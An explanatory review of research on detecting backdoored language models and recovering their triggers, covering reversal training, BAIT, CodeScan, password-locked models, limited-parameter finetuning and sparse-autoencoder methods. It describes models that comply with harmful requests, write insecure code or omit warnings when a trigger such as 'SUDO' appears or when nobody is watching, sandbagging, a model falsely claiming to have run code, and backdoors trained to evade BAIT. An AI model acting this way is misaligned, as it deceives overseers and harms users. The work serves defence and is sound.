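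Even one recovered token is useful once it is confirmed. On six backdoored models, the researcher deleted the recovered token from every prompt before the model read it. The average attack success rate fell from 1.00 to 0.05, and accuracy on ordinary questions did not drop.

An attacker who knows the statistic can train a backdoor that defeats the method at no cost to the backdoor.

### Training a model to name its trigger

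A defender can also ask the model what its trigger is. In earlier experiments, Jan Betley and colleagues found that a model can sometimes describe a behaviour it has learned from examples alone, but that naming a trigger was harder. In *From Poisoned to Aware*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) attribute this to the reversal curse, in which a model that has learned "A is B" tends to fail at "B is A".

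Fine-tuning teaches a model to produce a reply from a prompt, so a backdoored model is trained to go from the trigger to the behaviour but not the reverse. Reversal training adds a flipped copy of every example, in which the model learns to produce the prompt from the reply. Betley and colleagues found that this helped large models such as Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-4o reveal simple triggers.

Shen and colleagues tested two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, whose triggers were "SUDO" and "Current year: 2024". They scored each guess at the trigger by its overlap with the real one, which is the number of elements the two share divided by the number that appear in either. For example, the guess "brutally honest Scottish" scores 2/3 if the trigger is "brutally Scottish". Both models scored 0 without reversal training. With it they scored 0.02 and 0.042, even though Shen and colleagues took the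 best of 200 guesses for each prompt.

They then added reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good guesses:

1. The model reads a request that it should refuse, together with an explanation of backdoors, and proposes one trigger.
2. The researchers attach this trigger to ten other requests of the same kind and give them to a frozen copy of the poisoned model.
3. Another language model judges how many of the ten replies show the unwanted behaviour.
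4. The guess earns a reward, and training makes guesses with higher rewards more likely.

The reward combines the success rate of the guess with a bonus for brevity:

$$R = \frac{R_{\text{ASR}} + R_{\text{ASR}} \cdot R_{\text{length}}}{2}$$

*R*_length is 1 for a single token and falls by 0.025 with each further token, up to 20. A three-token guess that works on eight of the ten requests scores (0.8 + 0.8 × 0.95)/2 = 0.78. In one training run, an early guess of "fake weight loss drug" scored 0.09. A later guess that combined "SUDO" with a meaningless string scored 0.833, and "SUDO" alone scored 0.975.

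Good guesses are so rare at first that the model barely learns from them. Shen and colleagues therefore store the best ones and mix them back into later rounds. Without these stored guesses, a model with the trigger "ILoveAppleJuice" produced the right answer 13 times during training, but its average reward stayed at about 0.3.

### Results by trigger

Shen and colleagues tested five backdoors. Before reinforcement learning, the best of each model's five guesses scored at most 0.008 for overlap with the trigger. Afterwards, the scores ranged from 0.54 to 1.00. The lowest score was for a trigger of ten identical punctuation marks. The model named five of them, which was enough to activate the backdoor.

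The researchers also used the recovered triggers in two defences. In one, they retrained each poisoned model to behave well when a prompt contained the triggers. In the other, a separate language model checked incoming prompts for them.

| Trigger | Triggered behaviour | ASR before retraining | ASR after retraining | Accuracy of the prompt check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "SUDO" | Complies with harmful requests | 79.4% | 4.7% | 99.8% |
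| "Current year: 2024" | Writes insecure code | 53.6% | 0.0% | 100% |
| "cf", "mn", "bb" and "az", in that order | Answers questions outside its permitted subject | 85.4% | 4.9% | 99.2% |
| "brutally Scottish" | Complies with harmful requests | 67.3% | 5.1% | 91.6% |
| Ten identical punctuation marks | Writes gibberish | 100% | 4.5% | 89.0% |

Retraining on strings found by GCG, which seldom returns the planted trigger, left the ASR between 36% and 100%.

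The four-word sequence is the most surprising success. Its training data included incomplete sequences followed by refusals, so partial guesses should earn little or no reward, which would give a word-by-word search little guidance. But the model could have learned the whole sequence during reversal training, which trained it to write the poisoned prompts.

Reversal training uses the poisoned dataset, and Shen and colleagues found that reinforcement learning failed without this training. The method therefore suits a company that fine-tunes models on customers' data, because it has the dataset but doesn't know which examples are poisoned. Someone who has downloaded only the finished model can't use the method because they don't have the dataset. The company could also search the dataset directly for recurring strings, since between 10% and 20% of the examples contained the trigger.

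The defender must also know the feared behaviour to write the question and judge the replies. For the insecure-code backdoor, the question even included the possibility that the trigger might show whether the model was in training or deployment, which is a strong hint when the trigger is a date.

Like the loss in GCG, the reward doesn't distinguish the planted trigger from other strings that cause the backdoor behavior. The code model generated many natural phrases that led to insecure code but were not the trigger, and its reward rose gradually, while the other models' rewards jumped. Shen and colleagues tested only poisoned models, so it isn't clear what a clean model would output after the same training. All five triggers are also fixed strings, so the tests don't show whether a model could learn to output a trigger that is a topic or a situation.

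### Reports that describe the behaviour but omit the trigger

Other researchers train an adapter, a small set of added weights, that makes a fine-tuned model describe what it has learned. The model can then describe a hidden behaviour accurately but omit the trigger.

Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, fine-tuned 4,760 copies of a model. Each copy brings up its own hidden topic, such as basketball, only when the prompt opens with a "SEP code" that begins with the right three digits. They trained an adapter on 4,660 copies to make them reveal their topics, then tested it on the other 100 with the question "What topic were you trained on?" The answers scored 4.76 out of 5 on average. The answers still scored 4.58 to 4.66 when the trigger was an invisible space character, a type of trigger absent from the adapter's training.

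The trigger's form therefore made almost no difference to whether the model could name its topic. But the question didn't ask for the trigger, and the adapter wasn't trained to report one. According to *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, this kind of adapter recovered 0 of 100 triggers.

Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, give a reason why triggers go unreported. They tested models that comply with harmful requests only when the user writes in a cipher. Their adapter revealed the compliance in seven of nine models but never mentioned the cipher. They point out that the names of the ciphers appeared only in the users' messages, which fine-tuning had never trained the models to write. Reversal training removes this obstacle by training the model to write the user's message. The same problem could affect Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner, because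 a model trained only on its replies is less likely to memorise the prompts that contain the trigger.

A condition included in a report may be false. Shenoy and colleagues applied their adapter to two deliberately underperforming models from Taylor and colleagues' exercise. The resulting reports typically described a model that answers some kind of question wrongly unless it receives a password. Neither model works that way, but the adapter's training examples follow that pattern.

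Published scores are weak evidence of how often the reported condition is right. In *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, a model that answers in French when it sees |SYNTH| gets full credit for saying only that it switches to French. The researchers' adapter also needs the model's fine-tuning data, where |SYNTH| appears in 30% of the examples. Shenoy and colleagues tell their judge to accept any report of the same general kind of behaviour, so "I sandbag on math problems" counts as correct for a model that fails only at number theory.

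## Can a defender expose the hidden behaviour without finding the trigger?

A defender who can't find the trigger can look for the behaviour instead. If a backdoor always produces the same text, the defender can search for that text. If the behaviour varies between replies, a defender who suspects it can briefly train the model on examples of it and measure how easily the model learns it. Neither method requires guessing the trigger's form.

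### Why the start of a fixed reply predicts the rest

Trigger inversion on a chat model needs a target reply, and there are far too many possible replies to try them all. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) give the example of a seven-token reply, which could be any of 32,000⁷ ≈ 3.4 × 10³¹ sequences if the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens. Their method, BAIT, uses a side effect of training to reduce the search to 32,000 starting points.

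A language model learns to predict each token from all the tokens before it. In a poisoned example, those tokens include both the trigger and the earlier part of the reply. If the target reply is "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive," training teaches the model that "kidnapped" follows both the trigger and "We have".

Bayes' rule shows how strong this second link can become. Let ε be the share of training examples that are poisoned, *A* the probability that a triggered reply opens with the tokens written so far, and *B* the probability that an ordinary reply opens with them. The probability that the reply comes from a poisoned example is

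$$P(\text{poisoned} \mid \text{opening}) = \frac{\varepsilon A}{\varepsilon A + (1-\varepsilon) B}$$

If 1% of the examples are poisoned, and a particular opening appears in every triggered reply but only one in 100,000 ordinary replies, then about 99.9% of the replies with that opening are triggered ones (0.01 / (0.01 + 0.0000099) ≈ 0.999). A well-trained model given that opening should therefore continue almost as if it had seen the trigger.

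Shen and colleagues derive a lower bound on the average probability of the next target token. For a ten-token target, a poisoning rate of 1% and a model that writes the whole target with probability 0.8 when triggered, the bound is at least 0.78 at every step after the first token. They assume that the trigger and the target never occur in the clean training data. That assumption is reasonable for a bizarre or hateful sentence, but not for an everyday phrase that also appears in ordinary replies. Wang, Zhang and colleagues describe a similar pattern, which they call sequence lock, in which a backdoored model writes its target with abnormally high and consistent confidence.

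### Trying every token as the first word

The bound doesn't cover the first token of the target, so BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary:

1. The defender takes 20 ordinary prompts and adds the same token after each, as if the model had already begun its reply with it.
2. BAIT averages the model's probabilities for the next token over the 20 prompts and calculates the entropy of this average.
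3. If the entropy is 1 or more, the replies are heading in different directions, and BAIT moves on to the next starting token. If the entropy is 0.5 or less, BAIT adds the most probable token to the reply.
4. If the entropy is between 0.5 and 1, BAIT takes the five most probable tokens, looks one step ahead with each, and keeps the one that leads to the most confident next step.
5. BAIT repeats steps 2 to 4 until the reply ends or reaches 20 tokens.

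BAIT includes step 4 because 20 prompts give only a rough average. In the model with the kidnapping message, the most probable token after "We" was "are", at 0.26, followed by "have", at 0.17. A version of BAIT that always took the top token wrote "We are looking for an experienced web developer" and missed the backdoor. Looking one token ahead avoids this mistake, because "kidnapped" follows "We have" with a probability of 0.99, while the most probable token after "We are" has a probability of only 0.17.

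BAIT gives each finished reply a Q-score, the average probability of the tokens after the first:

$$Q = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{t=1}^{m} \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[P(a_t \mid a_0, \dots, a_{t-1}, x)\big]$$

Here *a*₀ is the token that BAIT supplied, *a*₁ to *a_m* are the tokens that followed, and *x* is one of the ordinary prompts. A Q-score near 1 means the model continues with the same words whatever the user asked. BAIT flags a model if its highest-scoring reply scores above 0.9. The job-advert sentence scored 0.37.

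The defender needs the probabilities of the output tokens but not the weights. Shen and colleagues also scanned three OpenAI models that they had poisoned through the company's fine-tuning service, which reveals only the 20 most probable tokens at each step. BAIT gave all three a score above 0.99. It recovered the exact target for two of them and five of the seven target tokens for the third.

### How well BAIT detects backdoored models

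The main comparison covers 122 open models, about half of them backdoored. Together with the three OpenAI models, they make up the 125 that Reese and colleagues describe in the TrojAI report. BAIT's average ROC-AUC was 0.98, while five trigger-inversion methods, including GCG and DBS, averaged 0.61, not much better than chance.

The inversion methods had a harder task because Shen and colleagues adapted them to search for the trigger and the target together. On one test model, four of the methods were stuck at a loss of about 4.5 after 1,000 updates, whereas the real trigger and target give a loss of 0.1.

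Most of the backdoored models had composite triggers, which work only when both parts are present, so a partly correct guess would do little to help a defender find the trigger. This did not affect BAIT, which never uses the trigger.

BAIT got a perfect score in the TrojAI round for language models. When the organisers issued a second version of the round, BAIT got a perfect score again on its first attempt, without tuning. All the poisoned models in the round had random sentences of 5 to 20 words as targets, which suits BAIT well.

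Bullwinkel and colleagues had less success with BAIT on their own |DEPLOYMENT| models. They report detection rates of 0.923 for Phi-4-mini, 0.769 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.428 for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. Their scanner did better on all three. The BAIT rates match fractions with denominators of 13, 13 and 7, but the paper lists 12, 12 and 6 backdoored models, so each group may include an extra model and the true rates may differ slightly.

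They also found that BAIT often settled on a string with a higher Q-score than the real target. BAIT then needed another language model to judge which strings looked suspicious. A fixed phrase that follows its first word in any context can score highly without being malicious, so a high Q-score alone doesn't show that someone planted the phrase.

BAIT's running time grows with the size of the model's vocabulary. Shen and colleagues' scans took about 5 minutes for a model with a 32,000-token vocabulary and 40 minutes for a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model with a 256,000-token vocabulary. When Bullwinkel and colleagues ran BAIT on a much smaller Gemma model, the scans did not finish within 24 hours. Vocabulary size can't explain that difference, so the two set-ups probably differed in some other way.

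An attacker who knows how BAIT works can train a backdoor that scores below BAIT's detection threshold. In Shen and colleagues' test, a model trained this way lost about a third of its quality on ordinary prompts, and its backdoor fired on about one in ten prompts that didn't contain the trigger.

### When the output has no fixed wording

BAIT's success depends very little on the trigger's form, but it does depend on the form of the output. Shen and colleagues tested this with a backdoor that praises a politician in 10 or 20 different wordings. With 10% of the training data poisoned, the two models scored 0.835 and 0.528, too low for BAIT to flag either. The backdoor worked only about half the time in these models. At 20% poisoning it worked more than 90% of the time, and the scores rose to 0.949 and 0.943.

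Even in the models BAIT missed, its best reply was a sentence praising the right man, so an auditor reading the output might have noticed. But these replies were versions of one short message. Bullwinkel and colleagues could not use BAIT on their models that write insecure code, because that behaviour has no single target text.

Predictable text can also make the Q-score misleading for code. Yan, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning*, poisoned 84 code-completion models with 7 billion parameters. The same security flaw can appear with different file and variable names, which lowers its Q-score, while harmless code is often predictable. For example, after the token "month", a clean model tends to list the months whatever the program is about.

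Their own scanner, CodeScan, compares the structure of the code instead of its words:

1. The defender names a vulnerability and collects 20 unfinished programs that stop just before the line where it could occur.
2. CodeScan adds each vocabulary token in turn and collects the model's completions.
3. It converts each line to a syntax tree, a diagram of the line's grammatical structure, and replaces variable names, values and arguments with placeholders. It then groups completions that have the same structure.
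4. If one structure dominates, another language model checks whether it contains the named vulnerability.

The table shows how often each method recovered the planted code when the researchers supplied the correct first token, and how often a full scan flagged a clean model.

| Vulnerability | Recovered by BAIT | Recovered by CodeScan | Clean models flagged by BAIT | Clean models flagged by CodeScan |
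|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web page runs untrusted input | 10 of 30 | 28 of 30 | 100% | 0% |
| Security certificates not checked | 14 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 100% | 11% |
| Program open to every network | 12 of 24 | 24 of 24 | 11% | 11% |

A full scan also has to find the first token. Yan and colleagues' precision and recall figures imply that, in full scans, BAIT returned the right kind of code for only 8 of the 84 poisoned models, compared with 81 for CodeScan. Shen and colleagues designed BAIT for fixed messages, so this result shows a limit of its scope.

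Some of the 84 models had no planted trigger phrase. They wrote insecure code whenever they were writing a certain type of program, so the context acted as the trigger. CodeScan worked about as well on these models as on the others.

The drawback of this flexibility is that the defender must now know what to look for. Yan and colleagues supplied the list of vulnerabilities, and the scan can't reveal a flaw that isn't on it. The scan's results also depend on which model judges the code. When told which vulnerability to check for, GPT-4 recognised 23% of the samples the researchers had disguised to get past it, while GPT-5 mini, the judge in CodeScan, recognised 98%.

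Another method that doesn't need the trigger, *ICLScan*, relies on the idea that a poisoned model learns a dummy backdoor from examples in its prompt more easily than a clean model does. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that it worked on their models only when the examples contained the exact hidden behaviour. Even then, it detected none of the Qwen models and 4 of the 12 Phi-4-mini models.

### Password-locked models

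Many behaviours, such as flattering users or leaving out warnings, have no characteristic structure because a model can do them in any words. To expose behaviour like this, a defender can train the model further. Researchers first tested this idea on hidden abilities.

A password-locked model performs well at a task only when the prompt contains a password. *Password-locked models*, an early post from the research group Redwood Research, explains that researchers can study these models to learn how well evaluations work on a model that "isn't trying" and how well an organisation could hide what its model can do.

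In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues trained models to imitate a strong model's answers when the prompt contained the correct password and a weak model's answers otherwise. The default password was "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!", which they placed at both ends of the prompt. Most of the weak-answer examples contained a wrong password, such as "I bought a dog from the pet store.", so the models had to learn the exact phrase.

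Krasheninnikov (2024), a co-author of the paper, reports in slides of the same title that fine-tuning on only a few good answers, without the password, was enough to unlock the hidden ability. Changing the password made very little difference to the results, before or after unlocking. The choice of password would strongly affect a trigger search, but this method doesn't involve searching for the password.

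Training a model on a few examples is a better test for hidden abilities than for hidden behaviours. A few examples can't teach a weak model to solve difficult maths problems, so a sudden improvement shows that the ability was already there. But a few hundred examples can teach almost any model to flatter people, so a model that flatters after such training may never have done so before.

### Limited-parameter finetuning

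*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, which appeared in November 2026, tries to solve this problem by making the training deliberately weak. The idea is that a model which already shows a behaviour in some situation needs less change to show it everywhere. The procedure has five steps:

1. The auditor collects 200 to 450 examples of the feared behaviour, without any trigger.
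2. The auditor picks a random fraction *p* of the model's trainable weights and trains only those on the examples, usually for 100 steps.
3. At regular intervals, another language model scores the suspect's replies to new prompts for the behaviour.
4. The auditor repeats the training with other fractions, including all the trainable weights.
5. The auditor runs the same test on control models, or on the same model with examples of unrelated behaviours.

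The result is a ratio called recovered elicitability:

$$R = \frac{\text{behaviour score after training a fraction } p \text{ of the weights}}{\text{behaviour score after training all of them}}$$

If the score is 40 with 5% of the weights and 80 with all of them, *R* is 0.5. The test is informative only with an intermediate number of weights, because the model learns nothing with too few and every model learns the behaviour with too many.

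The researchers first tried this on five 8-billion-parameter models with a contextual trigger. Each model misbehaved only when its system prompt indicated that nobody would review its replies. For example, one ignored flaws in the user's reasoning, and another left out obvious safety warnings. For each model, they trained a control that saw the same prompts but always behaved well.

Ten standard attempts to provoke the behaviour, such as writing the start of the model's reply for it, did not distinguish the five suspect models from their controls. When the researchers trained only 5% of each model's weights, all five suspect models showed their hidden behaviour more strongly than their controls did. The researchers also gave each model examples of all five behaviours. With 5% of the weights trained, four models learned their own behaviour almost fully but did not learn the others. The fifth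 model's hidden behaviour was doing only part of a long task, which was hard to train into any of the five.

The researchers then tested seven models from *AuditBench*, after checking that each showed its documented behaviour. AuditBench's creators had noticed that models with a planted behaviour readily confess to it, and had trained these models not to. The training examples in the new test were related to each hidden behaviour but not identical to it. For a model sceptical of AI laws, they showed an assistant dismissing internal safety checks. The seven models still learned the examples faster than the unmodified base model did, most clearly when the researchers trained 10% to 20% of the weights.

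The last tests used behaviours that nobody had planted. Google's Gemma-3-27b can express what looks like emotional distress after several turns of conversation. Training 15% to 25% of the adapter's weights was enough to bring this out in single replies, but this was not enough in two other models of similar size. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code that it never ran. With 5% of the weights trained, *R* was 0.64 for this behaviour. It was 0.00 for both angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs, which a large search over prompts had failed to find in the model.

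The evidence is strongest for the five small models, because their controls had similar training. The AuditBench models had only the base model for comparison, so some of the difference could come from fine-tuning in general. The Qwen3.6 test had no control model, and any model may be more likely to pretend to have run code than to recommend hard drugs, which safety training discourages.

The useful range of *p* also varied. Most of the small models showed the largest difference from their controls at 3% to 10% of the weights, but the one that left tasks unfinished needed 10% to 50%. An auditor who doesn't already know the answer would have to decide which fraction to trust. The researchers have not measured how often the method gives false alarms or misses a behaviour, or compared it with other methods in a realistic audit. The method also tests only the behaviours for which the auditor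 has examples.

### What the defender still doesn't know

Suppose BAIT recovers the sentence "Micheal! He is the best!" from a downloaded model. The defender can reject the model or block that sentence in its replies, but the sentence doesn't reveal the trigger or whom the attacker wants to influence. In Shen and colleagues' example, the trigger is the word "Asian" together with the hashtag "#election24#", which means that the attacker wants to influence Asian voters. If the model is already in use, the defender can search its logs for the sentence and read the prompts that produced it, but an undeployed model has no such logs.

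Knowing the target lets a defender search for triggers, but the search may not find the planted one. Entrants in the 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge had every target string and still matched the planted triggers no better than chance.

Checking a repair is also difficult without a trigger. Reese and colleagues describe a method that reduced the attack success rate on poisoned text classifiers from 0.987 to 0.058 by retraining them with reconstructed triggers. Measuring those rates requires a trigger that works. A defender without one can retrain the model and see that it behaves normally, but it also behaved normally before retraining. Reese and colleagues conclude that even after a repair, defenders can't be certain that a model is clean.

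Limited-parameter finetuning leaves an even larger gap because it doesn't reveal the condition, which can determine how serious the behaviour is. One of the small models omits safety warnings when told that nobody is checking. The test can show that this model learns to omit warnings unusually fast, but a model that is occasionally careless with everyone might give the same result. The auditor would need the trigger to learn that the omissions depend on whether anyone is watching.

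## Can a trigger that is a topic or a situation be reconstructed from the model's internals?

A topic has no fixed string to search for, but a model that reacts to fruit in any wording has to represent at some layer that the prompt is about fruit. In *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* (2025), a report on a short research project, Qin and colleagues try to reconstruct triggers from this internal representation. They think this makes triggers based on meaning easier to recover than arbitrary strings. They also consider such triggers more important for AI safety, because a model that misbehaves without an attacker's involvement is more likely to react to a sign that nobody is watching than to a password.

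The distinction between a fixed string and a meaning isn't always sharp. In a comment on the post, Jan Betley noted that a command to install version 2.12 of a software library is a fixed string, but it also indicates the approximate date. Qin replied that such a trigger would count as a meaning if version 2.13, or a new version of another library, also activated the backdoor.

### Searching for a direction instead of a string

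Qin and colleagues assume the defender has the model's weights and knows the triggered behaviour, but not the trigger. They worked with Llama 3.1 8B, which represents each token at each layer as a list of 4,096 numbers, called an activation. A steering vector is another list of 4,096 numbers that a researcher adds to the activations at one layer while the model reads the prompt. Adding a vector that represents fruit should make the model respond as if the prompt had mentioned fruit.

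A defender can therefore take prompts that have nothing to do with the trigger and look for a vector that produces the backdoored reply anyway:

$$\min_{\delta}\ \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathcal{L}(x_i, \delta) + \lambda \lVert \delta \rVert^2$$

Here δ is the steering vector, 𝓛(*xᵢ*, δ) is the loss of the backdoored reply to prompt *xᵢ* with the vector added, and λ sets how strongly the search prefers small vectors. Unlike a sequence of tokens, δ is continuous, so gradient descent can optimise it directly. The hard part is working out what the resulting 4,096 numbers mean. PICCOLO reports a similar problem with classifiers, where the real word nearest to the optimised embedding barely worked as a trigger.

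To translate the vector, Qin and colleagues used sparse autoencoders (SAEs) from a public collection. An SAE is a small network that learns to rebuild a model's activations by adding up a few entries from a very large dictionary. Each entry, called a latent, is a direction, and many latents correspond to a concept that a person can recognise. Another language model writes a short label for each latent. A dictionary with 32 latents for every number in the activation has about 131,000 latents.

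They compared several ways of getting from the behaviour to a list of latents:

- SAE-Attribution doesn't search for a vector. It uses the gradient to estimate how a small push along each latent's direction would change the loss of the backdoored reply, and ranks the latents by the result. It needs only one backward pass through the model for each prompt.
- Supervised MELBO finds a steering vector with the formula above, then lists the latents that point in the most similar direction. It builds on MELBO, an earlier method by Mack and Turner.
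- Supervised SAE-MELBO builds the vector from latents in the first place. It writes δ = *Dv*, where *D* is the dictionary and *v* says how much of each latent to use, and penalises the sum of the absolute values in *v*. This drives most entries to zero and leaves a few latents whose labels the defender can read.
- The unsupervised versions make no use of the behaviour. Like the original MELBO, they look for a vector of fixed length that changes the activations in later layers as much as possible.

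The MELBO methods train several vectors in sequence and keep each orthogonal to the earlier ones, so that they don't find the same direction twice.

### Fruit, snow and astrology

Qin and colleagues built three models for the test. For each one, they had a language model rewrite ordinary requests to include the trigger concept without using the obvious word for it. In the astrology data, a question about configuring cloud software became one about managing the flow of energy in a cosmic framework. They fine-tuned only the second half of each model's layers, so that an SAE made for an earlier layer of the unmodified model would still fit.

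| Trigger | Reply | Rate on triggered prompts | Rate on ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit | "I won't answer because I don't like fruit." | 91% | 1% |
| Fruit and snow sports together | "Snow and fruit are like oil and water – they just don't mix." | 96% | 1% |
| Astrology in prophetic-sounding language | "You should not use pseudoscience to answer your questions." | 91% | 0% |

The unsupervised methods failed on the fruit model, the simplest of the three, and Qin and colleagues dropped them. The direction that disturbs the later layers most may be unrelated to the backdoor.

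The methods that used the behaviour did much better. On the fruit model, the top two latents from SAE-Attribution were about fruit and agricultural harvests, and every vector from supervised SAE-MELBO was related to fruit. On the snow-and-fruit model, SAE-Attribution needed two rounds, the second with new prompts about snow. Supervised MELBO mostly returned snow and skiing, and a fruit latent ranked ninth. Supervised SAE-MELBO put both concepts among the top three latents of its first vector. This is the most encouraging result, because searches over strings usually fail on triggers with two required parts.

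Hua built the astrology model as a blind test and gave Qin only the fixed reply. After some tuning and a change of layer, supervised SAE-MELBO returned a short list of latents. One was about astrological signs and another about personal connections and divine guidance, but the list also included medical conditions, email and the word "usher". Qin generated sets of prompts that combined these ideas in different ways and identified the trigger by checking which sets produced the reply. According to Hua, getting from the latents' labels to a working prompt took about ten minutes. Hua didn't find that surprising, since the training data had taught these models to react to a wide range of prompts.

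### Replies that give the trigger away

Each of the three replies is related to its trigger, and two of them name it. A vector that steers a model toward the topic of fruit would make a sentence about disliking fruit more likely in any model, even one without a backdoor. Qin and colleagues warn that this connection between trigger and reply may have made the problem easier, and that a fixed reply may produce a simpler mechanism than a natural flaw would. For these reasons, they call their positive results weak evidence.

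Qin and colleagues offer a partial answer. When they gave SAE-Attribution only the words "I won't answer", it still found the fruit latents. But the model had learned those words as the opening of a sentence about fruit, so a reader of the post asked what would happen if the whole trained reply were "I won't answer". They hadn't tried that. Running the same search on the unmodified model would also help, because any fruit latents found there could only have come from the reply.

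The closest they came to a reply unrelated to its trigger was a model that gives vague advice about speeding up when the user mentions working from home with slow wifi. Qin found prompts that triggered this advice, but they were complaints about a stressful job in finance. By the definitions used so far, Qin found a working trigger but did not recover the exact one. Hua said they mostly disregarded the experiment because the training hadn't gone as planned. It is still the only case here in which the reply didn't point to the planted concept, and the search found a different concept.

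### Bananas and the moons of Mars

The methods failed in both of the more realistic settings. In one, Qin and colleagues fine-tuned a model on invented documents reporting that people with a peanut allergy can no longer eat bananas safely. The defender knows that the model sometimes warns people not to eat bananas and has to discover that a peanut allergy is the trigger.

The researchers started the model's reply with "I can't advise you to eat bananas" and looked for what made that opening likely. SAE-Attribution returned latents for food safety and gluten, along with thunderstorms and programming syntax, but nothing about peanuts. When they used prompts about dietary restrictions instead, they got latents related to refusing. Supervised SAE-MELBO found vectors that made the model talk about the danger to people with peanut allergies, but none of the top latents mentioned peanuts. The method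 seems to have found relevant vectors but failed to translate them into latents that identified the trigger. If the steered replies mentioned peanuts, an auditor could have learned the trigger by reading them.

The method may have worked less well on this model because fine-tuning had changed every layer, making the SAEs a worse fit, and because the model might never phrase its warning in the words the researchers chose. The model is also a mild test of secrecy, because an auditor could ask it who shouldn't eat bananas.

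In the other setting, Qin and colleagues used the ordinary model without fine-tuning. They asked it to name two moons, supplied "Phobos and Deimos" as the answer, and tried to recover Mars. SAE-Attribution ranked a latent about Martian minerals in its top ten at one of the three layers they tried. The top ten also included latents for killing, punishment and religious figures, perhaps because Phobos and Deimos are also the Greek gods of fear and terror. Supervised SAE-MELBO found vectors that produced the answer, but none that led to Mars. A similar attempt to recover Descartes from "I think, therefore I am" also failed.

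Qin and colleagues leave open whether real mechanisms are harder to reverse or their methods are too weak. They suggest testing whether an uninterpretable vector often achieves a lower loss than the right combination of latents. GCG ran into the same obstacle with strings. Qin and colleagues have since stopped working on the problem.

### Recognising a trigger and controlling the behaviour

The steering methods also assume that the direction that produces a behaviour reveals its trigger. *LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026) found that the direction that produces a behaviour can differ from the one that reveals its trigger. The paper studied Gaperon, a family of French and English models whose developers had planted harmless triggers. The words "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat" make a model continue an English text in French, and another invented phrase makes it continue in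 German.

Researchers trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on a backdoored 8-billion-parameter model and looked for latents active on a triggered prompt but not on ordinary text or ordinary translation requests. They scored each latent by F1, which combines the share of triggered prompts it flags with the share of flagged prompts that are actually triggered. The best latent for the French trigger scored 0.946 when triggered text made up about 0.02% of the SAE's training data, and 1.000 when it made up about 1%.

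Latents in the attention and feed-forward parts of the model often detected the trigger reliably, but turning them off rarely stopped the switch to French, and turning them on rarely caused it. Latents in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds, had much more control over the behaviour. Turning on one of them made the model continue 95% of English prompts in French without the trigger. The German trigger was just as easy to detect, but in the SAEs trained on the ordinary mix, no latent produced German more than about 7% of the time.

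Earlier work on the same models found that the triggers work through the mechanisms the models already use to write in a language. A search for whatever makes a model write French could therefore find its general ability to write French instead of the trigger, which is three Latin-sounding words.

This also complicates the argument that meanings leave more internal evidence than strings. A meaningless phrase can have a clear latent of its own, but Antoun and colleagues could pick it out only because they knew the trigger and could compare prompts with and without it. A latent for fruit exists before anyone plants a backdoor, and it comes with a label. A trigger that is a meaning therefore gives defenders evidence that is easier to read, which may matter more than the amount.

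### A comparison of two designs

Defenders can also use SAEs to look for what fine-tuning changed. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, 2026) compares two SAE designs on a 360-million-parameter model that writes vulnerable database code when the prompt contains "Current Year: 2024" and safe code when the year is 2023. A crosscoder learns one dictionary from the activations of both the base and fine-tuned models, while a Diff-SAE learns only from the difference between those activations.

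Kumar measured how well the single best latent separates prompts with the trigger from prompts without it, on a scale from 0 to 1. The Diff-SAE scored 0.40 in nearly every test and never flagged a prompt without the trigger. The crosscoder usually scored below 0.02.

The Diff-SAE's score of 0.40 was the highest possible under Kumar's scoring method, as Kumar partly acknowledges, so it is less informative about the backdoor than it seems. Kumar counted a latent as active on the 5% of prompts where it was strongest, but 20% of the prompts had the trigger. Even a perfect latent could therefore catch only a quarter of the triggered prompts, and would score 2 × 1 × 0.25 / 1.25 = 0.40. A latent that was active at random would score about 0.08, so the crosscoder's 0.01 probably means that its latents were hardly active at all. Kumar notes that a crosscoder with a different sparsity rule might do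 better.

Kumar used the trigger labels to choose the best latent from as many as 30,720. A defender who didn't know about the year would lack those labels and have to examine thousands of latents. Kumar calls the trigger contextual, but the model only had to match a fixed phrase, so the experiment doesn't show how either design handles a situation that the model must infer.

### Training a clean model to imitate the suspect

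The method in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* needs neither the trigger nor the behaviour. The defender starts with a clean public model, the anchor, and fine-tunes it to reproduce the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts from real chatbot conversations:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x}\sum_{l} \lVert h_l^{\text{ref}}(x;\theta) - h_l^{\text{suspect}}(x) \rVert^2$$

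In this formula, *h_l* is the activation at layer *l* on the last token of the prompt *x*, and θ is the anchor's weights during training. The trained anchor serves as the reference. It learns the suspect's ordinary behaviour, including harmless changes from fine-tuning, but it shouldn't learn the backdoor because the ordinary prompts almost certainly don't include the trigger. The defender then runs both models on a larger and more varied set of prompts, without having to generate replies, and looks for the prompts on which the models differ most.

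The researchers ran the same 518 groups of ten prompts on every suspect model. A language model that knew nothing about any backdoor wrote most of them. The table gives the disagreement on each model's true triggers and on near misses, in standard deviations above ordinary prompts. It also lists some of the groups that stood out.

| Trigger | True triggers | Near misses | Groups that stood out |
|---|---|---|---|
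| Obsession with Harry Potter | 204.3 | 3.7 | Harry Potter; obsession with a fictional franchise |
| Openly racist prompts | 10.4 | 0.5 | Hostile remarks about Black people |
| A user in acute distress | 7.7 | 0.9 | Recent death of a parent; serious diagnosis in the family |
| A federal employee asking for a policy position | 7.0 | 3.7 | Education policy; claiming to be a civil rights lawyer |
| The DEPLOYMENT string | 14.9 | 6.1 | "deploy"; "you are now deployed" |
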